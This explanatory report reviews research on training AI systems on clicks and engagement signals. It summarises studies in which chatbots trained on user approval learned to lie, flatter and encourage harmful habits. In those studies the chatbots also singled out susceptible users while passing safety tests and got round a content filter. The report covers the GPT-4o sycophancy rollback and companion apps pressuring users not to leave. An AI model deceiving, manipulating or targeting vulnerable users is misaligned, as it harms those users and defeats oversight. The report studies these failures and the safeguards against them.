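Companies have gone further in training AI on clicks than on any signal measured after the click, mostly to write short texts such as advertisements, headlines and email subject lines. In *Clickbait?*, an early academic attempt, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write headlines that maximised a sensationalism score. They had learned the score from headlines that attracted many comments. Maximising it alone produced unnatural phrases, so they had to balance it against training on ordinary headlines.

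Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, used clicks to choose subject lines for its emails. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Let AI Entertain You* that ChatGPT's subject lines did not beat Nextdoor's old method of copying the first few words of the post. In one test, ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", while the old method produced "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's more informative line got 56% as many clicks. Zeng and colleagues blame its resemblance to marketing, but the other line also happened to cut off before the subject of the petition.

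The researchers then trained a reward model on clicks to choose between the two subject lines for each post. Visits to Nextdoor rose by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%. These gains are modest, but they extend beyond clicks. The researchers also told the language model to preserve the user's own wording, which limited how much it could change the wording to attract clicks.

The largest published test comes from Meta's advertising business. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They used about 7 million pairs of human-written advertisements that differed only in their main text, and treated the one with the higher click rate as better. Every version had appeared at least 2,000 times. At a click rate of 3.1%, 2,000 appearances produce about 62 clicks,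 and that number typically varies by about 8 in either direction by chance. Many pairs therefore probably had the wrong text marked as better, which may help to explain why the reward model trained on them picked the text with the higher click rate in only about 57% of new pairs.

Even this weak reward model improved click rates. In a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with a model that imitated good advertisements, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. They also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which suggests they liked the model's output.

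Training for clicks had to stop early. The reward model's scores kept rising as training continued, but after a certain point the text became irrelevant or repetitive, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to overoptimisation. They chose which stage of the model's training to release using a small number of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data. The model also tended to write too much, so they subtracted points for length as well as for drifting from the original model.

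The researchers acknowledge that clicks are only a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They still describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. They measured clicks, views and the number of advertisements, but not sales, so that claim depends on the extra clicks being worth as much as the old ones. An advertisement that attracts curious people who don't buy would raise the click rate and cost the advertiser money. One check is that the model's text appears only if the advertiser selects it.

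Headlines give a clearer example of what a model can learn from clicks. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) describes tuning a model on Upworthy's archive of headline experiments. The method, direct preference optimisation, uses no separate reward model and adjusts the language model to make the winning headline in each pair more likely relative to the loser. Clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a seminar abstract on closely related work, reports that the share of headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%.

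Each of those experiments compared a few headlines for one article, at a time when "shocking" was presumably much rarer, so no reader saw a site where nearly half the headlines used the word. Training can spread a word to almost every headline even if it wins only slightly more often than it loses, and the archive can't show how readers would respond to so much repetition.

Click rates are also noisy. In one of Sudhir's examples, a headline had a 38% higher click rate than another for the same article, but they got only 26 and 19 clicks from about 3,000 views each, and a difference of seven clicks could easily be chance. A model trained on such pairs one at a time may learn from differences in wording that had no effect. Sudhir has a language model propose reasons why the winning headlines worked, keeps the reasons that improve results across the whole archive, and gives those to the headline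 writer. The abstract reports a modest preference for the new headlines, based on human evaluators rather than readers who had clicked. The evaluators preferred the new headlines 38% of the time and the standard ones 31.5%.

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by using one model to steer a headline towards engaging language and another to steer it away from clickbait. But a language model wrote the paper's clickbait examples on request, so they may differ from the clickbait that a model learns to write when it is trained on clicks.

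Clicks seem to work better as a reward for suggested searches. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that writes suggestions for the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The model is updated daily, with rewards based on clicks. In a 30-day test, orders attributed to the suggestions rose by 10.3% and seven-day retention by 3.7%. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised clicks by up to 16.7% over a model that had only imitated past user behaviour. Scores from a language model acting as a critic also rose. Clicks probably work better here because people see the whole suggested search before they click, so there is little for the model to withhold. Taobao could also check whether a purchase followed.

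### Has anyone trained a language model on time after a click?

No public study appears to have trained a language model on the time people spend on a page after clicking. Return visits are also rarely used as a direct training signal. Chai and Taobao measured them after training, and Han and colleagues warn that retention is hard to predict from a chatbot's replies because so many other things affect it. By contrast, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest trains its recommender on what users do later, and treats total time spent as a useful sign of longer-term activity. Chai's 30-day test gives some reason for caution about treating time spent that way.

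The closest case is a video recommender from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Its model generates codes that stand for videos, much as a language model generates words, so the training methods are similar. In one set of experiments in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the developers rewarded the model only for view-through rate, a measure of how much of a video people watch. In two of the reported settings, watch time rose by 3.2% and 5.2%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 9.9% and 15.1%. YouTube had seen the same pattern of less clicking and more watching in 2012. In Kuaishou's experiments, time in the app rose by only 0.4% and 1.5%, so much of the extra watching seems to have replaced other things people did there, and the report's figures don't show whether people preferred the change.

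The missing experiment would be easy to run with headlines. A developer could repeat the Upworthy training but reward the model only for clicks after which the reader stayed longer than ten seconds. The model would write only the headline, so it couldn't pad the article or slow the page down. It would score well mainly by attracting people who want to read that article, which is roughly what Facebook hoped to encourage in 2014. It might still learn to promise something that appears near the end of the page, so that readers stay while they look for it. A model that also wrote the article, as a chatbot in effect does, could waste readers' time in all the ways a publisher can.

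## Can a model raise engagement by misleading or influencing its users?

Unlike a padded article, a chatbot receives each person's response before it writes the next message. Over a conversation, it can therefore change what the person believes, feels or wants, and so how they rate it or how long they stay. In simulations, language models trained on users' approval learned to lie to them and encourage their bad habits. In experiments with real people, emotional pressure prolonged conversations after the participants had said goodbye. Nobody has shown that training for engagement produced such pressure in a released product, but OpenAI suspects that training on users' ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter people in April 2025.

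### Changing the user to change the signal

An article can also change a reader's mind, but it is finished before anyone responds and is the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot can adapt its replies to each user. Suppose a user rates each of a chatbot's ten replies. Ten honest replies get 7 points each, for a total of 70. If the first reply instead makes the user anxious and dependent on reassurance, it gets 5 points, but the nine reassuring replies that follow get 8 each, for a total of 77. Training on the total therefore favours the harmful first reply, even though training on only the next rating would favour the honest one.

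*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how a recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its predictions by learning more about its users' tastes or by making the users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by driving away the unpredictable ones or by changing the interests of those who stay. One defence is to train the recommender only on the next click, so that it isn't rewarded for how users change later.

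Krueger and colleagues found that this defence can fail if developers also select among several recommenders. In a simulation, they trained 20 recommenders at once and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each recommender still learned only from immediate results, but the selection favoured those whose users had become more predictable. With selection, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster.

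The simulation assumes that showing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that people who like the top article become more likely to return. The experiment therefore shows that selection can speed up such changes, but not that real readers change this way. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each recommender between separate copies of the simulated audience, so that it wouldn't benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the recommender simulation.

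Chatbot developers also select among versions. If a company trains on single replies but releases whichever version brings back the most users, it could favour a chatbot that makes people dependent on it, even though the training didn't reward dependence.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders trained directly on long-term engagement. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that are convenient, given what they expect the recommender to show them. Some preferences also make users choose more consistently. The chance that a user picks an item is proportional to

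(how common the item is) × exp(β × how well it matches the user's preferences)

where β measures consistency. Suppose half the items have a match of 1 and half a match of 0. A user with a β of 1 picks a matching item 73% of the time, and a user with a β of 4 does so 98% of the time. The recommender can therefore raise engagement by moving people towards preferences that come with a high β.

The table compares a recommender trained on the next choice with one trained on engagement over the whole ten-step simulation. The first row shows the items' scores under the preferences users had when they chose them.

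| How the items were scored | Trained on the next choice | Trained on long-term engagement |
|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By users' starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the preferences users would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement, but its choices had no value by users' original standards. A platform can observe only the behaviour behind the engagement figure, so it would conclude that the service had improved. Carroll and colleagues chose conditions to produce this effect, and they note that nobody has measured how often it happens in practice.

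Starting preferences can't be the only standard, because a change in preferences isn't necessarily harmful. Someone might come to enjoy jazz through a recommender, for example. Carroll and colleagues use the third row to allow for natural change, though random recommendations also influence people. When they added both alternative scores to the training goal, the long-term recommender stayed much closer to users' starting preferences. Engagement fell by 30%, although they call the loss slight.

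### Language models trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit users who approve of harmful replies. (This Williams is not the author of the mobile search study.) The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, and used other language models to play the users.

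The researchers set up four kinds of conversation. In the first, users describe a destructive habit, such as gambling, and want encouragement. In the second, users ask the chatbot to book something, but the booking system returns an error that they can't see. In the third, they ask whether to try something risky. In the fourth, they ask political questions that reveal their own views.

Taking the user's point of view, a language model rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing two replies to the same message. They collected new conversations with the updated chatbot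 and repeated the process.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and explained how to manage the inventory so that nobody would notice. The chatbot also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to agree with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

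Most of this is flattery or lying, and the chatbot didn't need to change the user first. The conversations about habits and politics lasted only one reply. The risky-advice conversations come closer to the problem that Krueger and colleagues described. The chatbot's first reply affects whether the user takes the risk, and users who take it have a good experience and rate the next reply more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and more users went ahead. But Williams and colleagues wrote the simulation so that users who took the risk gave better ratings, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

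They also don't claim to have shown a lasting change in what users want. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two turns. They expect better training methods to make manipulation over longer conversations more effective, which is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

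### Targeting the users who reward it

Because it may be unrealistic to assume that every user would reward encouragement to gamble, Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments on destructive habits with a mixture of users, most of whom gave good ratings only to sound advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to identify those users from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving most other users appropriate advice.

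Such behaviour is easy to miss. If a reviewer reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 36% chance that none involves one of the susceptible 2% of users. The chatbot trained on this mixture also scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

At first, the descriptions of susceptible users said or implied that they were gullible. In later experiments, where half the users were susceptible, the descriptions differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because describing someone as gullible made the original model more careful. When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to identify susceptible users through conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users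 and 20% of those with the others.

The simulated users in the experiments need to resemble only a small group of real users that the chatbot can recognise, which is the strongest reason to take the experiments seriously. An editor who tests a chatbot may see something quite different from what a vulnerable user sees, whereas an article has the same text for every reader.

### How two attempted fixes fared

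Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But the chatbot scored better on the safety tests, so a developer relying on them might have thought the fix had worked.

The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot learned from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk people out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often missed this because a remark about the weather looks harmless without knowing why the chatbot made it.

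By contrast, the filter detected most of the harmful replies in the conversations about habits and politics. The chatbot still learned to produce such replies, even though it was trained only on borderline replies that had passed the filter.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to reason privately before it replied. It almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user, and sometimes wrote openly about manipulating people for their own benefit. This suggests that asking a trained model to explain itself would be a poor way to check its behavior. The reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so it doesn't show that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

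### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI has described a similar problem in a released product. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

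In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a more detailed explanation on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

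OpenAI added this reward, the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The cause is less certain. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they "may have played a part". It believes that the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased flattery further because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. It had also seen memory increase flattery in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have tested their effect directly.

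An invented example shows how several individually harmless changes could combine to cause the problem. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.7. If the developer adds the ratings to the reward with a weight of 0.3, the frank reply still scores higher, at 1.06 to 1.01. But if the developer also adds a second signal with the same scores and weight, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.22 to 1.12. Testing each signal separately would not reveal the problem, because the frank reply scores higher when only one is added.

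### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The company was already studying emotional reliance on chatbots and had published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) with the MIT Media Lab a month before the update, but that kind of research wasn't yet part of its pre-release checks.

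Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test couldn't provide much independent evidence because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just started using as a reward. If training had taught the model to earn approval through flattery, those ratings would have made the flattery look like an improvement.

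Press reports suggest that return visits also influenced OpenAI's decisions about ChatGPT. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for an article that The Star reprinted as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the article as reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI overruled the team after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success.

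If these reports are right, OpenAI chose which version to release partly on the basis of return visits, whether or not it ever used them as a training reward. Selecting among versions in this way undermined the defence in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. The reports don't show that the chatbot changed what its users wanted, since they may simply have enjoyed the flattery.

OpenAI had also been training models on users' preferences for longer than its two accounts suggest. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way did not score much better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked the model. Engineers kept relying on the method for later updates,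 although some employees had warned against overusing it.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. These changes address the failure it described, in which it trusted favourable A/B results over testers' accurate impressions of the model.

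OpenAI had already promised, in its first account, to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help if the problem is that people enjoy flattery today and regret it next month. It could make things worse if the chatbot changes what people want, because a longer period gives it more time to do so and rewards it more for the result. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender trained on long-term engagement served users' starting preferences worse than the one trained on short-term engagement. The effect depends a lot on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, which it didn't explain.

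Fortune (2026) reported that shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day. Some objected that the newer GPT-5.2 didn't understand them in the same way, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Their behaviour and stated wishes both favoured the old model. They may have been right about what was good for them, or months of use may have shaped their judgment. Satisfaction ratings collected at that point couldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

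### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when someone tries to leave. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a scripted farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times for each app and classified the replies.

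| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, or described the chatbot as hurt. De Freitas and colleagues report that the apps used such tactics in 37.4% of replies, or 31.2% if Flourish, a wellness app, is included. They call the 1,200 farewells real, but the user was simulated and only the apps' replies were real, so this part of the study can't show how people respond.

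In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a second experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies, with a plainer version of the neutral reply than in the first experiment. They rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app on a 100-point scale.

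| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 s | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 s | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 s | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 s | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 s | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 s | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics prolonged the conversation. Participants in every group, including the neutral one, said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to continue. The neutral group stayed for only 16 seconds on average, so the different replies caused the longer stays in the other groups.

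De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger explained the extra time, but enjoyment didn't. They also read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In about three quarters of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed just long enough to be polite. A system that rewarded every extra message would have counted these replies as successes.

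The most effective reply, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", works like a clickbait headline by withholding information so that the user stays to get it. It kept people six times as long as the neutral reply did, and readers were no more likely to say that they would quit the app. A company that watched for users quitting might therefore detect the replies that beg or grab but miss this one.

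A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested this reply after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. It worked equally well after both, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a relationship built over time. People who received it were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing the conversation more. The experiments didn't follow anyone for weeks or months, and a tactic that works once may annoy people or lose its effect when an app repeats it every evening.

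### Did training for engagement cause it?

The study doesn't show why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues list training, developers' instructions and unintended effects of adjusting a model as possible causes. A chatbot could also have learned dramatic farewells from fiction or from a description of its character as clingy. Because the wellness app used no pressure, the researchers think a company's aims matter. But a single app is weak evidence, and this one differs from the others in many ways.

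Chai is the only company in the study known to have published tests of training on conversation length, yet its app used emotional pressure less than the other four commercial apps. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, and the other companies may train for engagement without saying so. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out engagement training as a cause of this pressure, but it doesn't support the idea that it is the main one. Meta's experiment with heart reactions produced the opposite fault, a chatbot that said goodbye too soon.

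Williams and colleagues suspect that training on user feedback could have led some chatbots to encourage vulnerable people to do serious harm. They point out that the best-known cases came from some of the few apps publicly known to train this way, including Chai. But these apps also attract people who want emotional support, which could produce the same pattern.

To test whether an engagement reward makes a model pressure users to stay, a company could train two copies of the same model, one with the reward and one without, and send both the same scripted goodbyes. If pressure became more common only in the first copy, the reward would be the cause.

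### What companies say they train on

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* says that the company uses "real signals" to train the system that chooses between a fast model and a slower one. The signals it lists are when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. Time spent and return visits aren't on the list, but the word "including" introduces it, so there may be other signals. The list also concerns the choice between models, not how each model writes its replies.

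OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and describes advertising as a source of revenue. Advertising revenue gives OpenAI a reason to want people to return, but it isn't evidence that the company rewards its models for bringing them back. In December 2025, Schechner and colleagues described Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more ambitious long-term projects.

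A company that promised not to train on time spent could still reward replies that users like in the moment, as OpenAI did in April 2025, or choose which finished version of a model to release by how many people return. To judge the risk, outsiders would need to know which signals the company uses to train its models and which it uses to decide what to release.

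## Which safeguards make engagement signals safer to train on?

Most published safeguards either improve the signal that a system learns from or limit how strongly the system is optimized for it. They help when the signal is roughly right, but none of them is a way to check whether it is. A developer needs a measure of value that isn't used in training to check that. Asking users is the obvious way to get one, but several platforms already train on users' answers too.

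### Training on survey answers

Survey predictors address the gap between what people do and what they say they want. A platform asks a small random sample of users about something they have just seen, trains a model to predict the answers, and uses the predictions to rank items for everyone. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where five of seven platforms said they used such surveys. People seldom choose anything below four on a five-point scale, so one YouTube survey offered answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". YouTube uses predictions of these answers in ranking, but the paper cites no figures for the effect on satisfaction.

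Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that predicts users' ratings of Reels, Facebook's short videos. Users rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta reduces each rating to a yes or a no, and trains the model to predict it from the main ranking system's existing predictions and some new features.

| | Earlier rule | Survey predictor |
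|---|---|---|
| Videos it classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of its predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos were matches, so a rule that called every video a mismatch would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Facebook's earlier rule. The new model's accuracy is about 11 percentage points higher than that of the all-mismatch rule, a moderate improvement.

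In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Users, not the model, gave these ratings, so the predictor did change how people answered. But Meta appears to have used the same survey for training and testing, so the test can't reveal a fault in the question. For example, a video about betting systems may perfectly match a compulsive gambler's interests and still be bad for them.

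Models that predict survey answers are also weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a normal distribution, picking the item with the highest predicted answer out of 100 improves the average actual answer by 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for a perfect predictor.

The other weakness is that the people who answer may not be typical. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) mentions a standard correction, which weights each answer by one divided by the person's chance of answering. In the earlier example, an article satisfied 700 of its 1,000 readers but got seven good ratings and nine bad ones. Satisfied readers had a 1% chance of answering, so each good rating counts as 100 readers. Dissatisfied readers had a 3% chance, so each bad rating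 counts as about 33. The corrected totals are 700 good and 300 bad, which match the actual numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied readers.

A platform can't do this calculation in practice because it doesn't know how likely satisfied and dissatisfied people are to answer. It has to estimate the chance from things it can see. *Retentive Relevance*, a study at Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, used age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. If dissatisfied people are still more likely to answer than satisfied people of the same age, region and habits, the error remains.

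### Do other signals cost usage?

The commercial objection to these signals is that people will use the product less, and ranking by engagement does increase use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people given a largely chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. But a chronological feed doesn't use engagement predictions, whereas most platforms that use surveys keep those predictions and add the survey results to them.

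Usage appears to have held up better in recent trials of added signals. Meta says that retention improved in the Reels test, but gives no figure. Bakhshi and colleagues tested a different survey question, asking people how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. The answers predicted next-day return better than engagement or two other survey questions did. A ranking that used predicted answers improved both engagement and retention in a 14-day A/B test.

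Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question around returning and judged it by how well it predicted returning, so the gain in retention is unsurprising. The gain shows that a survey can serve the business, but it is little evidence that people were better off. The wider evidence has the same problem, because platforms try many questions and have good reason to keep and publicise the ones that don't reduce usage. The experts at the workshop reported that some of their survey predictors correlated with long-term retention and others didn't, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the point.

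In the largest recent trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), independent researchers used a browser extension to test alternative rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the normal ranking. The other participants got one of five alternatives, such as a feed with added news from reliable sources or one that promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts.

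| Outcome, averaged over the five alternatives | Change |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of political polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Index of users' experiences | −0.038 standard deviations |

The losses of time were small, and people spent more time on X under rankings that its owner hadn't designed. That is decent evidence against the assumption that changing a platform's own ranking always reduces use. But Stray, Baker and colleagues measured active time on desktop computers, not retention, and excluded anyone who removed the extension within a week. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes, so a signal that is unrelated to engagement and good for society can still fail to match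 what users want.

Companies may also accept some loss of engagement. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) argues that executives care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement to get it. People with long experience of large platforms argue similarly in *Lawfare* that a company that wants to last has to consider more than engagement. This weakens the objection where good service brings people back, but not where good service means people need the product less, as with the one clear video on pairing earphones. No company appears to have published a trial that trained a chatbot on users' later judgments instead of engagement and measured the effect on retention.

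### Long-running control groups

Some harms and benefits appear only after months, so a company that tests each change for a week or two can choose wrongly every time. To detect these delayed effects, it can keep a random group of users on an older version, or without a particular feature, for much longer.

According to documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook tested its quality rules by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer of them. The biggest effects came from switching off the rules against clickbait and ad-filled pages. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's.

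A two-week test would have favoured clickbait in the first case and trashy videos in the second. These cases are the best public evidence for keeping control groups for a long time, though both accounts are second-hand and lack detail.

Even with a long-running control group, a company sees only the effects it decides to measure. If a chatbot makes people dependent on it, they may still be more active after two years. The comparison also misses changes in what publishers write, because publishers write for the ranking that most users have and the control group sees the same articles.

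### Combining signals that fail in different ways

A second signal helps most if its errors occur on different occasions from the first signal's. Suppose value and random error contribute equally to each of two signals, so that each has a correlation of 0.71 with value. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the signals raises the correlation to 0.82. If their errors correlate at 0.8, averaging raises it only to 0.73, so the second signal adds almost nothing.

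Reading time and pages viewed probably share many errors, because a gripping but worthless story raises both. Chai's combined label also drew both parts from the same conversation. A button for hiding posts is more promising. People use such negative signals only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, according to a 2022 Facebook analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but Facebook trained a model to predict them and added it to the ranking. The share of posts that people called worth their time in a survey rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. The survey is a somewhat independent check, because it wasn't the signal that Facebook had added.

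Unrelated errors in two reward models can still become related during training. If a chatbot produces a style of reply that both models overrate, training will make that style more common, even if the models seldom overrated the same ordinary reply.

### Minimum scores instead of weights

Developers usually combine signals as a weighted sum, which lets a very high score on one make up for a low score on another. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a system may likewise accept a penalty in return for a larger reward later, and suggests that blocking an action can work better than discouraging it.

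Han and colleagues' untested idea of counting predicted hearts only for very helpful replies is similar. The table applies such a rule to four replies to the same question, using invented scores out of 10 and a minimum helpfulness score of 7.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted hearts | Sum | Hearts, if helpful enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and plain | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Accurate and warm | 8 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
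| Warm but vague | 7 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| Cheerful goodbye | 5 | 10 | 15 | Rejected |

Ranking the replies by the sum puts the goodbye first. The minimum rules it out but leaves the vague reply in first place, because helpfulness above 7 earns nothing. A chatbot trained this way would tend to become only as helpful as the minimum requires. Applying the minimum first and then ranking the remaining replies by the sum avoids both problems here and puts the accurate, warm reply first. Either version depends on the helpfulness score being right, and a chatbot that learned to sound helpful could pass with a poor answer.

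Developers already use all-or-nothing rules for simpler requirements. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes chatbots whose replies earn a reward of 1 if they pass separate checks on format, length and novelty, and 0 if they fail any. The same formula could include a check for helpfulness, which it currently lacks.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested the related idea of giving each reward a target. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of the model's reply resembled that of a human's, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. Training on either reward alone first raised a separate quality score and then lowered it.

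Moskovitz and colleagues estimated the pair of reward levels at which quality peaked, then trained the model to reach those levels while staying as close as possible to the original model. The weight on each reward rose when the model fell short of its target and dropped when the model overshot. This gave better results than fixed weights and held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets that were 10% too high or too low gave worse results, so the method needs fairly accurate targets. The quality score was an average of automatic measures, with no human ratings. They acknowledge that every method they tried needs some access to the true measure of quality.

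### Limits on training and groups of reward models

Developers can address overoptimisation by limiting how far training moves a chatbot from its starting point, since a reward model is most reliable for replies like those it was trained on. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe several versions of this limit, including tighter penalties for drift and stopping training early when warning signs appear.

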